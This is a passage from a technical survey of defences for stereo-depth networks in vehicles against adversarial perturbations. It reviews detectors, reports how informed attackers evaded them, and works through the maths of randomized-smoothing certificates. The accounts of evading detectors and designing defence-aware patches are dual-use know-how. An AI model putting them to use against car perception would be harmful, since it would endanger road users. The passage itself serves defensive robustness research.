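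| Classifier | Largest change limited, same type in training | Largest change limited, other type in training | Total size limited, same type in training | Total size limited, other type in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 98.5% | 81.3% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| CaffeNet | 97.8% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 84.2% |
| VGG-F | 98.6% | 98.1% | 92.5% | 92.5% |

These accuracies are high for patterns that the detector had never seen, but too low for use in a car. An accuracy of 98.5% allows a false alarm rate of up to 3%, or 1,080 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second. Detection also depends heavily on the strength of the pattern, as the 81.3% for GoogLeNet shows. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this result to the smaller total size of GoogLeNet's perturbations, about 2,400 compared with 2,850 for the other two networks, although the limit on the largest change was the same for all three.

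The defence worked less well when it had been trained on perturbations made for a different network. Against CaffeNet perturbations with a cap on their largest change, the classifier with the whole defence in place kept 95.2% of its accuracy on clean images when training had used CaffeNet's patterns, and 73.8% when it had used GoogLeNet's. The paper gives no detection rates for this case, so the drop could come from the detector, the repair network or both.

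Akhtar and colleagues propose keeping the repair network and the detector secret, and acknowledge that stronger attacks become possible if an attacker knows the repair network. They expect such attacks to be easier to detect, but their main experiments do not include any.

### Why a fixed pattern is easier to learn

A fixed pattern leaves the same small change at the same position in every image, so a detector can add up evidence from all the pixels. Suppose the defender knows the pattern v exactly. A simple detector multiplies each pixel x(p) by the pattern's value there and sums the products:

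T = Σ v(p) · x(p)

In an attacked image, the perturbation adds v(p)² to T at every pixel, while the scene's contributions are positive about as often as negative and largely cancel. If the pattern changes each of N pixels by a levels and the scene varies with a standard deviation of s levels, the attack raises T by a√N / s standard deviations.

The images in the SUP experiments have 256 × 640 pixels, so √N is about 405. If filtering out the smooth parts of the scene leaves variation of 10 levels, a pattern of 5 levels raises T by about 200 standard deviations, and one of 1.3 levels (ε = 0.005) by about 50. This rough calculation is too optimistic because neighbouring pixels are correlated. If only one pixel in a hundred counts as independent, the figures fall to 20 and 5.

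The sum would fail on image-specific perturbations, because their signs change from image to image and their contributions cancel too. To detect these, a detector has to learn how a perturbation relates to the image it is added to. Metzen and colleagues showed that detectors can learn this for the attacks they tried, and concluded that, of the many possible harmful perturbations, those attacks produce ones that follow a consistent pattern.

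### Why a new pattern may look different

A detector can memorise one fixed pattern and still miss others. Metzen and colleagues note that earlier work had found many universal perturbations for the same network that have little in common. Akhtar and colleagues made use of this by keeping the correlation between any two of their patterns at or below 0.15, where identical patterns score 1. A detector that had memorised one pattern would get at most 15% of the full signal from another of equal size. Retrained stereo networks show a similar weakness, since they resisted known SUPs far better than new ones.

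The detector of Akhtar and colleagues probably generalised because it uses the strength of each wave pattern and ignores its sign. Two striped patterns with the same stripe width, one shifted sideways by a quarter of a period, have zero correlation but similar frequency content. If universal perturbations for one type of network share a typical texture, a detector can recognise a new perturbation from its frequency coefficients even when it matches no earlier perturbation pixel by pixel.

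The repeated tile in SUPs should leave an even clearer trace, although this is a derivation and nobody appears to have tested it. A pattern that repeats every 64 pixels contains only waves that fit a whole number of times into 64 pixels. In a 256 × 640 image, that is one frequency in 40, so these frequencies receive 40 times as much power as they would if the pattern's power were spread evenly. A detector could compare them with their neighbours without knowing the tile's content.

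That advantage depends on the tile's size. Tiles of 16 and 32 pixels also repeat every 64 pixels, so the same comparison would cover them. A 128-pixel tile would put only about a quarter of its power on the expected frequencies, a 48-pixel tile about a ninth, and a full-size pattern about a fortieth, which is no more than chance. Resizing also changes the period, so a 64-pixel tile in the camera's image would no longer be 64 pixels wide in the network's input. A detector trained only on 64-pixel tiles could therefore score almost perfectly by learning the period, then fail against a pattern that Berger and colleagues have already built.

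### Ten detectors under three kinds of attacker

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors for image classifiers, including the one by Metzen and colleagues. They considered three attackers, which correspond to the three levels of knowledge introduced in the first section.

The unaware attacker used a stronger attack than most of the detectors' designers had, and six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective against it than their designers had reported. Metzen and colleagues' detector had caught 99% of simple attacks, but the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the stronger ones, with a false alarm rate of 28%.

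The fully informed attacker evaded all ten detectors. The attacker did not need a larger perturbation to evade five of them, and needed only a slightly larger one to evade three. The other two helped only on simple images. To evade Metzen and colleagues' detector, the attacker needed a perturbation 34% larger on average, which was still invisible.

The partly informed attacker, who trained a substitute detector on other data, did nearly as well. On handwritten digits, attacks that fooled a substitute for Metzen and colleagues' detector also evaded the real one 84% of the time, and 98% of the time when the perturbations were 28% larger. Keeping a detector's weights secret, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend for theirs, may therefore give little protection if the attacker can guess its design.

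Of the ten detectors, those that use a second neural network were the least effective. The most resistant one measured how much the classifier's answers varied when parts of it were switched off at random. On CIFAR-10, evading it required perturbations about five times larger, though they were still imperceptible. The first informed attack on this detector failed, with 60% of the attacked images still caught, but a better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is secure, and this also applies to the edge-comparison detector of Klingner and colleagues.

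### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work has not overturned these findings. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them, including thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020. *A Few Large Shifts* tested its own detector against a fully informed attacker. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it reports that the detector alone scored only 21% to 23% for robustness, and it acknowledges that the attack stresses the detector substantially.

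The most detailed recent test is by Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*. They trained a copy of the classifier, called the verifier, on attacks designed to mislead both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the class the original classifier chose. They set the thresholds to reject about 5% of clean images, then attacked the verifier and four standard detectors, using full knowledge of each one's score. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels.

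The four standard detectors missed between 97% and 100% of successful attacks on three sets of images. The area under the ROC curve was at most 0.37, and usually below 0.1. An area below 0.5 means that the detector usually scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones, so lowering the threshold would mainly have added false alarms.

The verifier did much better, but it still missed 51% to 57% of the attacks. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 22% to 29%. Its success came from training against informed attacks. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, removing that training raised the share of missed attacks from 53.8% to 99.8%.

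The verifier also missed many perturbations of a type that was absent from its training. It was trained on attacks that limit the largest change to the image. When attacks limited the total size of the change instead, 38% escaped detection on one set of images and about 95% on the other two. An attacker who knows what a detector was trained on can look for a type of perturbation that the training left out.

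Detectors that read hidden layers also depend on the network they were trained with. Different networks represent the same image differently, so replacing the protected network can make its detector useless. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this problem for image classifiers by keeping the core of the old detector and training small connecting layers to translate the new network's features. On average, this detected attacks better than training a new detector, although a new detector remained competitive when very little data was available. The old network must keep running alongside the new one, which would add considerable computation for stereo. A detector that reads only the two camera images would avoid this dependence on the network.

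### The closest test on a matching task

Optical flow networks are closer to stereo networks than image classifiers are, because they output a value for every pixel instead of one label. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss et al., 2023) tested two defences against adversarial patches on seven optical flow networks. Both defences use fixed rules instead of training, so the study gives evidence about detecting and repairing images for a matching network, but it doesn't test how well a trained detector generalises.

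Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) and Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP) both divide each image into overlapping blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and flag the blocks with the sharpest colour changes relative to the rest of the image. LGS then darkens the flagged areas, while ILP fills them in from their surroundings. An attacker who knows about the defence designs a patch with it in place and penalises sharp colour changes that would trigger it.

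The table gives the results for ILP, the gentler of the two defences, on KITTI 2015. Clean error is the average error without an attack, in pixels. The other columns show how much the patch changed the estimates outside the area it covers, also in pixels.

| Network | Clean error, no defence | Clean error, ILP | Ordinary patch, no defence | Ordinary patch, ILP | ILP-informed patch, ILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
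| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 16.46 | 73.74 | 4.66 | 55.26 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 11.10 | 12.77 | 1.78 | 3.11 | 3.25 |
| SpyNet | 24.03 | 24.74 | 1.48 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| PWCNet | 13.26 | 14.52 | 2.17 | 3.29 | 4.25 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 1.36 | 0.33 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| GMA | 0.61 | 1.39 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 1.41 | 1.81 |

ILP more than doubled the clean error of the three most accurate networks, including RAFT, on which RAFT-Stereo is based. Street scenes contain many sharp edges, and ILP painted over real detail that the networks needed for matching. LGS increased the clean error slightly more, to 1.42 pixels for RAFT.

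Only FlowNetC gained any protection, and most of it disappeared when the attacker knew about ILP. On the other six networks, patches moved the estimates more with the defence than without it. Scheurer and colleagues traced this to the damage the defence does across an unattacked frame. When a patch has extreme contrast, the defence alters the patch and leaves the rest of the image intact, which changes the estimates there. A plain chessboard had the same effect, moving RAFT's estimates by 1.53 pixels with ILP and 0.19 without it.

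Part of that movement is an improvement, because the patch stops the defence from damaging the rest of the frame. The robustness measure counts any movement as harm, so it overstates how much the defences help the attacker. The loss on clean frames is a more reliable result.

A stereo detector that only raises an alarm would avoid this loss because it leaves the images unchanged. But these rules would work against few of the attacks on stereo. A SUP changes colours by at most 5 levels and would not stand out among the sharpest edges in a street. A printed board with holes and hard edges probably would stand out, along with fences and railings.

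### A fair test on stereo

Testing a trained detector for SUPs would need many different perturbation pairs as well as many images. Akhtar and colleagues tested each detector on only five unseen patterns of the type it had trained on. A detector that recognises all five could still miss up to 45% of new patterns, at 95% confidence, and testing more images with the same five would not lower that limit. Lowering it to 5% would require 59 patterns without a miss. At 5.5 to 12 hours per SUP, making 59 would take two to four weeks on one graphics card, which is feasible for a research group.

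The test pairs should differ from the training pairs in ways an attacker can easily choose. If training uses SUPs made for AANet and PSMNet, testing should include pairs made for DeepPruner and for a newer design such as RAFT-Stereo. If training uses 64-pixel tiles, testing should include tiles of 48 and 128 pixels and full-size patterns. Results for each group should be in separate columns, because a high average could hide complete failure on one group.

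A detector trained with only clean images as negative examples may learn to recognise any faint noise. The negatives should therefore include random noise of the same size as the SUPs, since this noise barely affects the networks. They should also include rain, fog, frost and the other natural corruptions used in *RobustSpring*, as well as harmless fixed patterns such as dirt on the lens or marks from image compression. JPEG compression works in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and anything that repeats every 8 pixels also repeats every 64, so compressed video could trigger a detector that looks for the tile's 64-pixel period.

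The perturbed and clean images should also go through identical processing. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that worked on handwritten digits only because the margins of clean images were almost always exactly black, while attacks left faint marks there. Something similar could happen with stereo if researchers add a SUP to a resized image without rounding the result to whole grey levels. A detector could then identify perturbed images by their fractional values without learning anything about the attack.

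Testing against an attacker who knows about the detector needs the most care. A fair test would use new SUPs built against the stereo network and the detector together, with several attack objectives. It would measure the largest D1 error that escapes detection at a false alarm rate low enough for use in a vehicle.

Stereo detectors may do better in such a test than the detectors for image classifiers did. The attackers in Carlini and Wagner and in Vashagh and Razavi-Far could tailor each perturbation to its image, whereas a SUP has to evade the detector on most scenes with one fixed pair of perturbations. No one appears to have measured how much this restricts the attacker.

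Training a stereo detector against informed attacks is also harder, because making a new SUP takes hours and the verifier's training needs new attacks for every batch of images. The defender could instead keep a pool of SUPs and adjust each one slightly after every batch, so that the SUPs and the detector develop together. The pool would still need varied tile sizes and target networks, or the detector could overfit to it.

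## Proving a bound on the disparity error by adding random noise

A certificate covers even attacks that nobody has tried, which a detector may miss even if it has caught every known attack. Block matching and census matching have proven bounds because their rules are simple enough to analyse by hand. Stereo networks are too complicated for that, but randomized smoothing can certify a network without analysing its layers, by running it on many noisy copies of the input. A limited search found no published certificate for a stereo, single-image depth or optical flow network, so the stereo figures in this section are calculated from theorems for other tasks.

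### Votes for classes, medians for numbers

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard version for image classifiers. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the classifier on the result, repeats this many times and outputs the most common label. If a share p_A of the noisy copies receives the most common label and a share p_B the runner-up, no perturbation shorter than

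R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the output. Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The length of a perturbation is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared changes. If 84.1% of the noisy copies receive the label "car" and the other 15.9% "road", R equals σ.

The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of the clean image and those of the attacked image largely overlap when the perturbation is small compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, so a stronger guarantee would need more information about the network.

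Disparity is a number, so the outputs for the noisy copies can't be combined by majority vote. They can be averaged, but *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) showed that the guarantee for an average depends on the full range of possible outputs. If disparities lie between 0 and 192 pixels and the average is 30, a perturbation of length σ is only guaranteed to keep the average between 4 and 95 pixels. The bounds are this wide even if nearly every noisy copy gives a disparity close to 30, because the average alone doesn't rule out a few extreme values.

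Chiang and colleagues therefore used the median. Let m(x) be the median disparity over noisy copies of the stereo pair x, and let q(p) be the disparity that a share p of those copies falls below. For any perturbation v of length at most r,

q(Φ(−r/σ)) ≤ m(x + v) ≤ q(Φ(r/σ))

The proof reduces disparity estimation to classification. For r = σ, it defines y as the disparity that 84.1% of the noisy outputs on the clean pair fall below. Labeling each output by whether it is below y gives a two-label classifier, so the earlier guarantee applies. At worst, the perturbation reduces the share below y from 84.1% to 50%, so the median still does not exceed y. The same argument with 15.9% gives a lower limit on the median.

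### The bound for a single pixel

The table shows two invented pixels at r = σ.

| Pixel | 15.9% quantile | Median | 84.1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number plate | 29.2 | 30.0 | 31.1 |
| Sky | 1.5 | 2.0 | 50.0 |

With KITTI's cameras at full width, the number plate is about 13.0 metres away, and no perturbation of length σ can move the median estimate outside the range 12.5 to 13.3 metres. For the sky pixel, some noisy copies already produce a disparity of 50 pixels, so the proven range is about 8 to 260 metres.

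A car has only the received images, which an attacker may have changed. The theorem still helps because the clean pair lies within the same distance r of the received pair. The defender can compute the quantiles from the received pair, and the median for the clean pair must lie between them. This limits how far the attack has moved the estimate, but does not show that the estimate from the clean pair was correct.

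The defender cannot compute the quantiles exactly, so must estimate them from a finite number of runs and widen the limits to allow for sampling error. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 runs and required 99.999% confidence in each limit. At r = σ, that means using roughly the 12.5% and 87.5% points of the sample instead of the 15.9% and 84.1% points.

### Why the bound is empty for a full-size SUP

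The limit on a SUP is the largest change to any colour value, but the theorem uses total length. Two colour images of 256 × 640 pixels contain 983,040 values. If each changes by ε, the length is

r = ε · √983,040 ≈ 991 · ε

At ε = 0.02, r is 19.8, so with σ = 0.25 the ratio r/σ is 79. The two quantiles are then so close to 0% and 100% that the proven range is the network's full output range. Even at ε = 0.002, where SUPs have a negligible effect, the ratio is 7.9, and the upper limit would be a disparity that only about one noisy run in 10¹⁵ exceeds.

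The number of runs limits the usable ratio. If the defender takes the smallest and largest outputs from 2,000 runs as the bounds, the ratio can be at most about 2.5 at 99.999% confidence. Using 100,000 runs raises this maximum only to 3.7. A certificate for a length of 0.25 would cover a change of only 0.06 grey levels in every colour value of the stereo pair.

More noise would lower the ratio, but the network has to find matches in the noisy images. A ratio of 2.5 at ε = 0.02 requires a σ of almost 8, or nearly eight times the difference between black and white. The noise in *RobustSpring* moved RAFT-Stereo's estimates by 20 pixels on average, and even σ = 0.25 is more than twice that noise level.

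Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, since averaging neighbouring pixels removes some of it. This doesn't help when the limit is on the change to each colour value, because doubling an image's height and width doubles both the noise it can tolerate and the length of a perturbation that changes every value by ε. The problem also arises outside stereo. *GSmooth* (2022) cites two earlier analyses which found that smoothing suffers from a "curse of dimensionality" when the limit is on the largest change to any value.

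No other method could prove a tight bound for every perturbation of length 19.8 either, because some of these perturbations change the correct disparity. A perturbation of that length could change every value in a 46 × 46 pixel square of one view by a quarter of the full range. That is enough to erase a small object from the right image and repaint it a few columns away. The object's true disparity would then be different, and an accurate network should report the new one. A useful certificate therefore has to exclude such concentrated changes, which a SUP can't make because it can alter each value by only 0.02.

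### Restricting the attack to a repeating tile

The simplest restriction, which Berger and colleagues imposed on their perturbations, is to repeat a tile of 64 × 64 pixels. A pair of these tiles has only 24,576 free values. The defender can treat the tile pair as the input, draw noise for it and repeat that noise across each image. The theorem then applies to the length of the tile pair, which is at most 3.1 at ε = 0.02.

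Earlier certificates for shifted and rotated images, described in *GSmooth*, add noise to the few numbers an attacker controls instead of to each pixel. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also describes noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, which certifies regions with a matching shape.

The table applies the calculation to several tile sizes, with σ = 0.25. The last column gives the largest change that 2,000 runs could cover if every value changed by that amount, using the most extreme outputs as limits.

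| Perturbation pair | Free values | Length at ε = 0.02 | Ratio r/σ | Largest change covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 983,040 | 19.8 | 79 | 0.16 grey levels |
| 128 × 128 tiles | 98,304 | 6.3 | 25 | 0.5 grey levels |
| 64 × 64 tiles | 24,576 | 3.1 | 12.5 | 1.0 grey levels |
| 16 × 16 tiles | 1,536 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 4.1 grey levels |

For 64-pixel tiles, the ratio of 12.5 at ε = 0.02 is still far too large. At ε = 0.005 it falls to 3.1, for which about 13,400 noisy runs could be enough. A SUP of that size crafted for PSMNet gave it an error of 29%, so a certificate against a harmful SUP is possible in principle. But the certificate's upper limit would be a disparity that fewer than one noisy run in a thousand exceeds, so a few bad runs would make the range too wide to be useful.

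The certificate would cover a 64-pixel pattern wherever it starts in the image, and tiles of 16 or 32 pixels. It would not cover tiles of 48 or 128 pixels, or a pattern that rectification has distorted.

Repeated noise may also affect a stereo network differently from independent noise. Each noise tile appears 40 times in a view, so a pixel's noise matches that of another pixel 64 columns away. The theorem still holds, but the estimates might vary more, which would widen the bounds. Nobody appears to have measured this.

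### A guarantee for every pixel at once

A 256 × 640 disparity map has 163,840 pixels. If each pixel's upper and lower limits each have a 0.001% chance of being wrong, a frame will contain about three wrong limits on average. The usual correction divides the permitted chance of error among all the limits, so 99.9% confidence in the whole frame requires each limit to have only about a 3 × 10⁻⁹ chance of being wrong.

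This correction has little effect on median smoothing, because the same noisy runs provide the quantiles for every pixel. At r = σ with 2,000 runs, the upper limit rises from about the 87.5th percentile of the sample to the 88.7th. The largest usable r/σ falls from 2.5 to 2.3.

Pixels with unstable outputs cause more difficulty. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) encountered this problem in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, where they certified networks that label each pixel by object type. If a certificate has to cover all the labels, one pixel that changes label under noise can reduce the certificate's radius to almost nothing. Certifying each pixel separately and reporting the smallest radius has the same weakness.

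The method abstains at unstable pixels. It labels a pixel only if more than a share τ of noisy copies of the image give that pixel the same label, where τ is at least one half. Every labelled pixel then has the same certified radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(τ). With τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, for example, the radius is 0.17. The method uses one set of runs to guess each pixel's label and a second set to test whether enough copies agree, so that the guess doesn't bias the test. It certified the correct label for up to 88% of pixels on the street scenes of Cityscapes and up to 55% on Pascal Context, a more varied set of photographs.

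A stereo version could abstain wherever the proven range extends more than 3 pixels from the median. Counting those pixels and any whose median could be badly wrong would give an upper limit on the D1 error under attack. The method would probably abstain often on sky, on blank walls, and near the outlines of objects, where noise can switch an estimate between foreground and background. Fischer and colleagues also found many abstentions at the borders between object types.

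This upper limit on D1 error would probably be too high, because it allows the attacker a different perturbation for each pixel, and a single perturbation usually can't be the worst case for all of them. Fischer and colleagues mention an earlier method that reduces this excess when each output depends on a small part of the input, but they note that modern segmentation networks use information from the whole image. Stereo networks with strong aggregation also use information from the whole image.

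The method needs too many runs to be practical in a moving car. One run of RAFT-Stereo takes 0.58 seconds, so 2,000 runs would take about 19 minutes per frame. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) chose the number of runs separately for each image and certified classifiers more than three times faster. This reduced the certified radius by up to 0.05, a fifth of a radius of 0.25. A developer could certify recorded scenes offline, but the guarantee applies only to the median over noisy runs, so the car would still have to compute that median.

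### Results on classification and regression

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of images against perturbations of length up to 0.5, and for 12% against perturbations of length up to 3.0. The noise also lowered accuracy on unattacked images, to 67% and 44% respectively. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a perturbation of length 3.0 can change every colour value by about 2 grey levels.

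The first test of median smoothing, on object detection, gave much weaker results. Chiang and colleagues tested the detector YOLOv3 on 5,000 photographs, with σ = 0.25 and perturbations up to a length of 0.36. They measured average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are right. The original detector scored 48.66%, and the best smoothed version scored 32.04%. The certified average precision, which is guaranteed under every permitted attack, was only 4.18%.

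Some of this loss comes from having to match boxes, a problem stereo does not have because a disparity map always has one value at each pixel. The number and order of a detector's boxes can change with the noise, so software has to decide which boxes correspond before it can take medians. Without careful sorting and grouping, the certified figure was 1.24%.

Noise is a problem for both tasks. Chiang and colleagues ran a denoising network before the detector, and without it the best average precision fell from 32.04% to 9.49%. In *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024), which certifies image-quality scores, the denoiser learned to preserve the scores as well as the images. A stereo denoiser could learn to preserve disparities in the same way, and the guarantee would cover the denoiser and the stereo network together.

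The defender could also choose the noise level for each scene. In *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to do this for image classifiers. An attacker could mislead that network too, so they protected it with median smoothing and took the worst result over every noise level the network might then choose. For stereo, this step would add to an already large number of runs.

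A recent alternative returns to the average but uses more information about the outputs. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, first derived a bound from the variance V of the outputs under noise:

largest change in the average = √V · √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1)

If a pixel's disparity varies by 1 pixel under noise and r = σ, its average can move by at most 1.3 pixels. At r = 2.5σ, the limit is about 23 pixels. For a 64-pixel tile, where r = 12.5σ, it is about 10³⁴ pixels, so the formula doesn't avoid the problem of dimension.

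Zhang and Frank obtained tighter bounds by also estimating how steeply the average changes with the input. They tested the method on two tasks that each output a single number, using 100 images per task and 90% confidence. The bound had to keep the estimated angle of a rotated handwritten digit within 10 degrees, and the estimated age of a person in a photograph within 6 years. The table compares the average certified lengths with those of α-smoothing, an earlier method that discards extreme outputs before averaging.

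| Task | Image size | α-smoothing | Variance, average and output range | Gradient added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit angle | 28 × 28, grey | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| Age | 64 × 64, colour | 0.817 | 1.651 | 2.152 |

On the small face images, a perturbation of length 2.152 can change every colour value by about 5 grey levels, as much as the strongest SUPs do. On a stereo pair of 256 × 640 pixels, a perturbation of the same length can change every colour value by only half a grey level.

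The age result also used very strong noise (σ = 0.75). Such noise can make a predictor's outputs more similar across faces, which makes them easier to certify but less useful. A predictor that always output "40 years" would have an unlimited certified radius. Reports of a stereo certificate should therefore always include the disparity error on clean images.

Zhang and Frank's guarantees rely on an approximation that becomes exact only as the number of runs grows without limit. In a check on 100 digits, a search for attacks found two that succeeded within the certified length. For most of the other digits, the attacks needed to be two to five times longer than the certified length.

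When Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed detector directly, the share of objects it found fell by only 1.1%, although the certified figures were very low. Adding noise and taking the median could similarly protect a stereo network from SUPs better than the calculations above can prove.

In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing without claiming a proven bound. Their networks predict where a vehicle will drive next, and the defence averages the predictions from 20 noisy runs. On simulated left turns, it reduced one network's average error under the strongest attack from 2.95 to 1.43 metres, with no loss of accuracy on clean data. On real roundabouts, another network's error under attack fell from 6.34 to 2.71 metres, but its clean error rose from 0.12 to 0.34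 metres. Some noise settings made the attacks on that network more harmful.

### Using the fact that every scene gets the same perturbation

Smoothing certifies each scene separately, as if the attacker could design a new perturbation for each one. A universal attacker has to use the same perturbation for every scene, which can allow a much stronger guarantee.

Suppose an attacker controls a single number v between −0.02 and 0.02, and a scene fails when its score is negative. Scene A's score is 0.01 − v, and scene B's is 0.01 + v. A fails at v = 0.02 and B fails at v = −0.02, but no value of v makes both fail, because the two scores always add up to 0.02. Certifying the scenes together proves that at least one doesn't fail, which certifying them separately cannot show.

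*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) described the first certificate of this kind. For each image, the method computes a linear formula that the network's score can't fall below. An optimisation program then looks for one perturbation that makes as many of these formulas as possible negative. The result is a lower limit on how many images the network still classifies correctly.

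*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) improved the linear formulas. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A straight line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 never rises above the ReLU, so any slope in that range gives a valid lower bound. Zeng and colleagues fixed the slopes for each image separately, whereas Banerjee and Singh adjusted them for several images together, to make it as hard as possible for one perturbation to mislead the network on all of them. They reported substantially more precise results.

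The mathematics shows how much a shared perturbation can help. Write the lower limit for scene i as c_i + L_i · v, where L_i gives the effect of each value of the perturbation. If the weights λ_i are positive and sum to 1, at least one scene keeps a score of at least

Σ λ_i c_i − ε · Σ | Σ λ_i L_i |

The outer sum in the second term runs over the values of the perturbation, and the inner sum runs over the scenes. If a change helps the attacker in one scene and hurts the attacker in another, the two effects cancel before the absolute value is taken. With 40 equally weighted scenes and random signs, the second term shrinks by a factor of about 6. If a tile repeats 40 times within one scene, the effects of its copies can cancel in the same way. SUPs work because the signs are not random, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

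This formula uses the largest change directly, so it avoids the conversion to length that makes smoothing ineffective. The linear lower limits can still become very loose in a deep network, because the range of possible outputs usually widens from layer to layer. Another option is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change relative to the length of the input change. Cohen and colleagues describe such global constants as very loose for expressive networks, and Zhang and Frank note that Lipschitz methods scale poorly to deep networks.

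Exact proofs avoid this looseness but are feasible only for much smaller networks. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that none had worked on a network with more than about 100,000 activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output). A single layer of PSMNet's aggregation, with 32 channels and 48 disparity levels at quarter resolution, has about 15.7 million for a 256 × 640 image pair. An exact proof for a universal attack must also cover every scene at once. Banerjee and Singh call exact proofs over several inputs practically infeasible even for small networks, because computing time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

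Other parts of stereo networks would need new bounds. Banerjee and Singh consider only ReLU networks, while the soft argmin uses exponentials. In AANet's deformable convolutions, a perturbation can affect both the features and where the network samples them. In RAFT-Stereo, uncertainty would carry over from each correction to the next.

A stereo proof would also need to apply to scenes outside the test set. Zeng and colleagues derived error bounds for a whole population of images from a random batch. An attacker who can choose a new perturbation for each batch can do at least as much damage on average as one who must use the same perturbation for all batches, so the average certified result over many random batches is a conservative estimate for the population. Frames from one drive are too similar to count as a random batch of street scenes.

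Training can make these bounds easier to prove. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) trained image classifiers to resist perturbations shared across images, rather than the worst perturbation for each image separately. Accuracy on clean images was up to 10.3% higher than with the usual certified training. For stereo, a realistic first attempt would use a small ReLU network that matches short rows of pixels over a few disparities, with a repeating tile as the only permitted attack.
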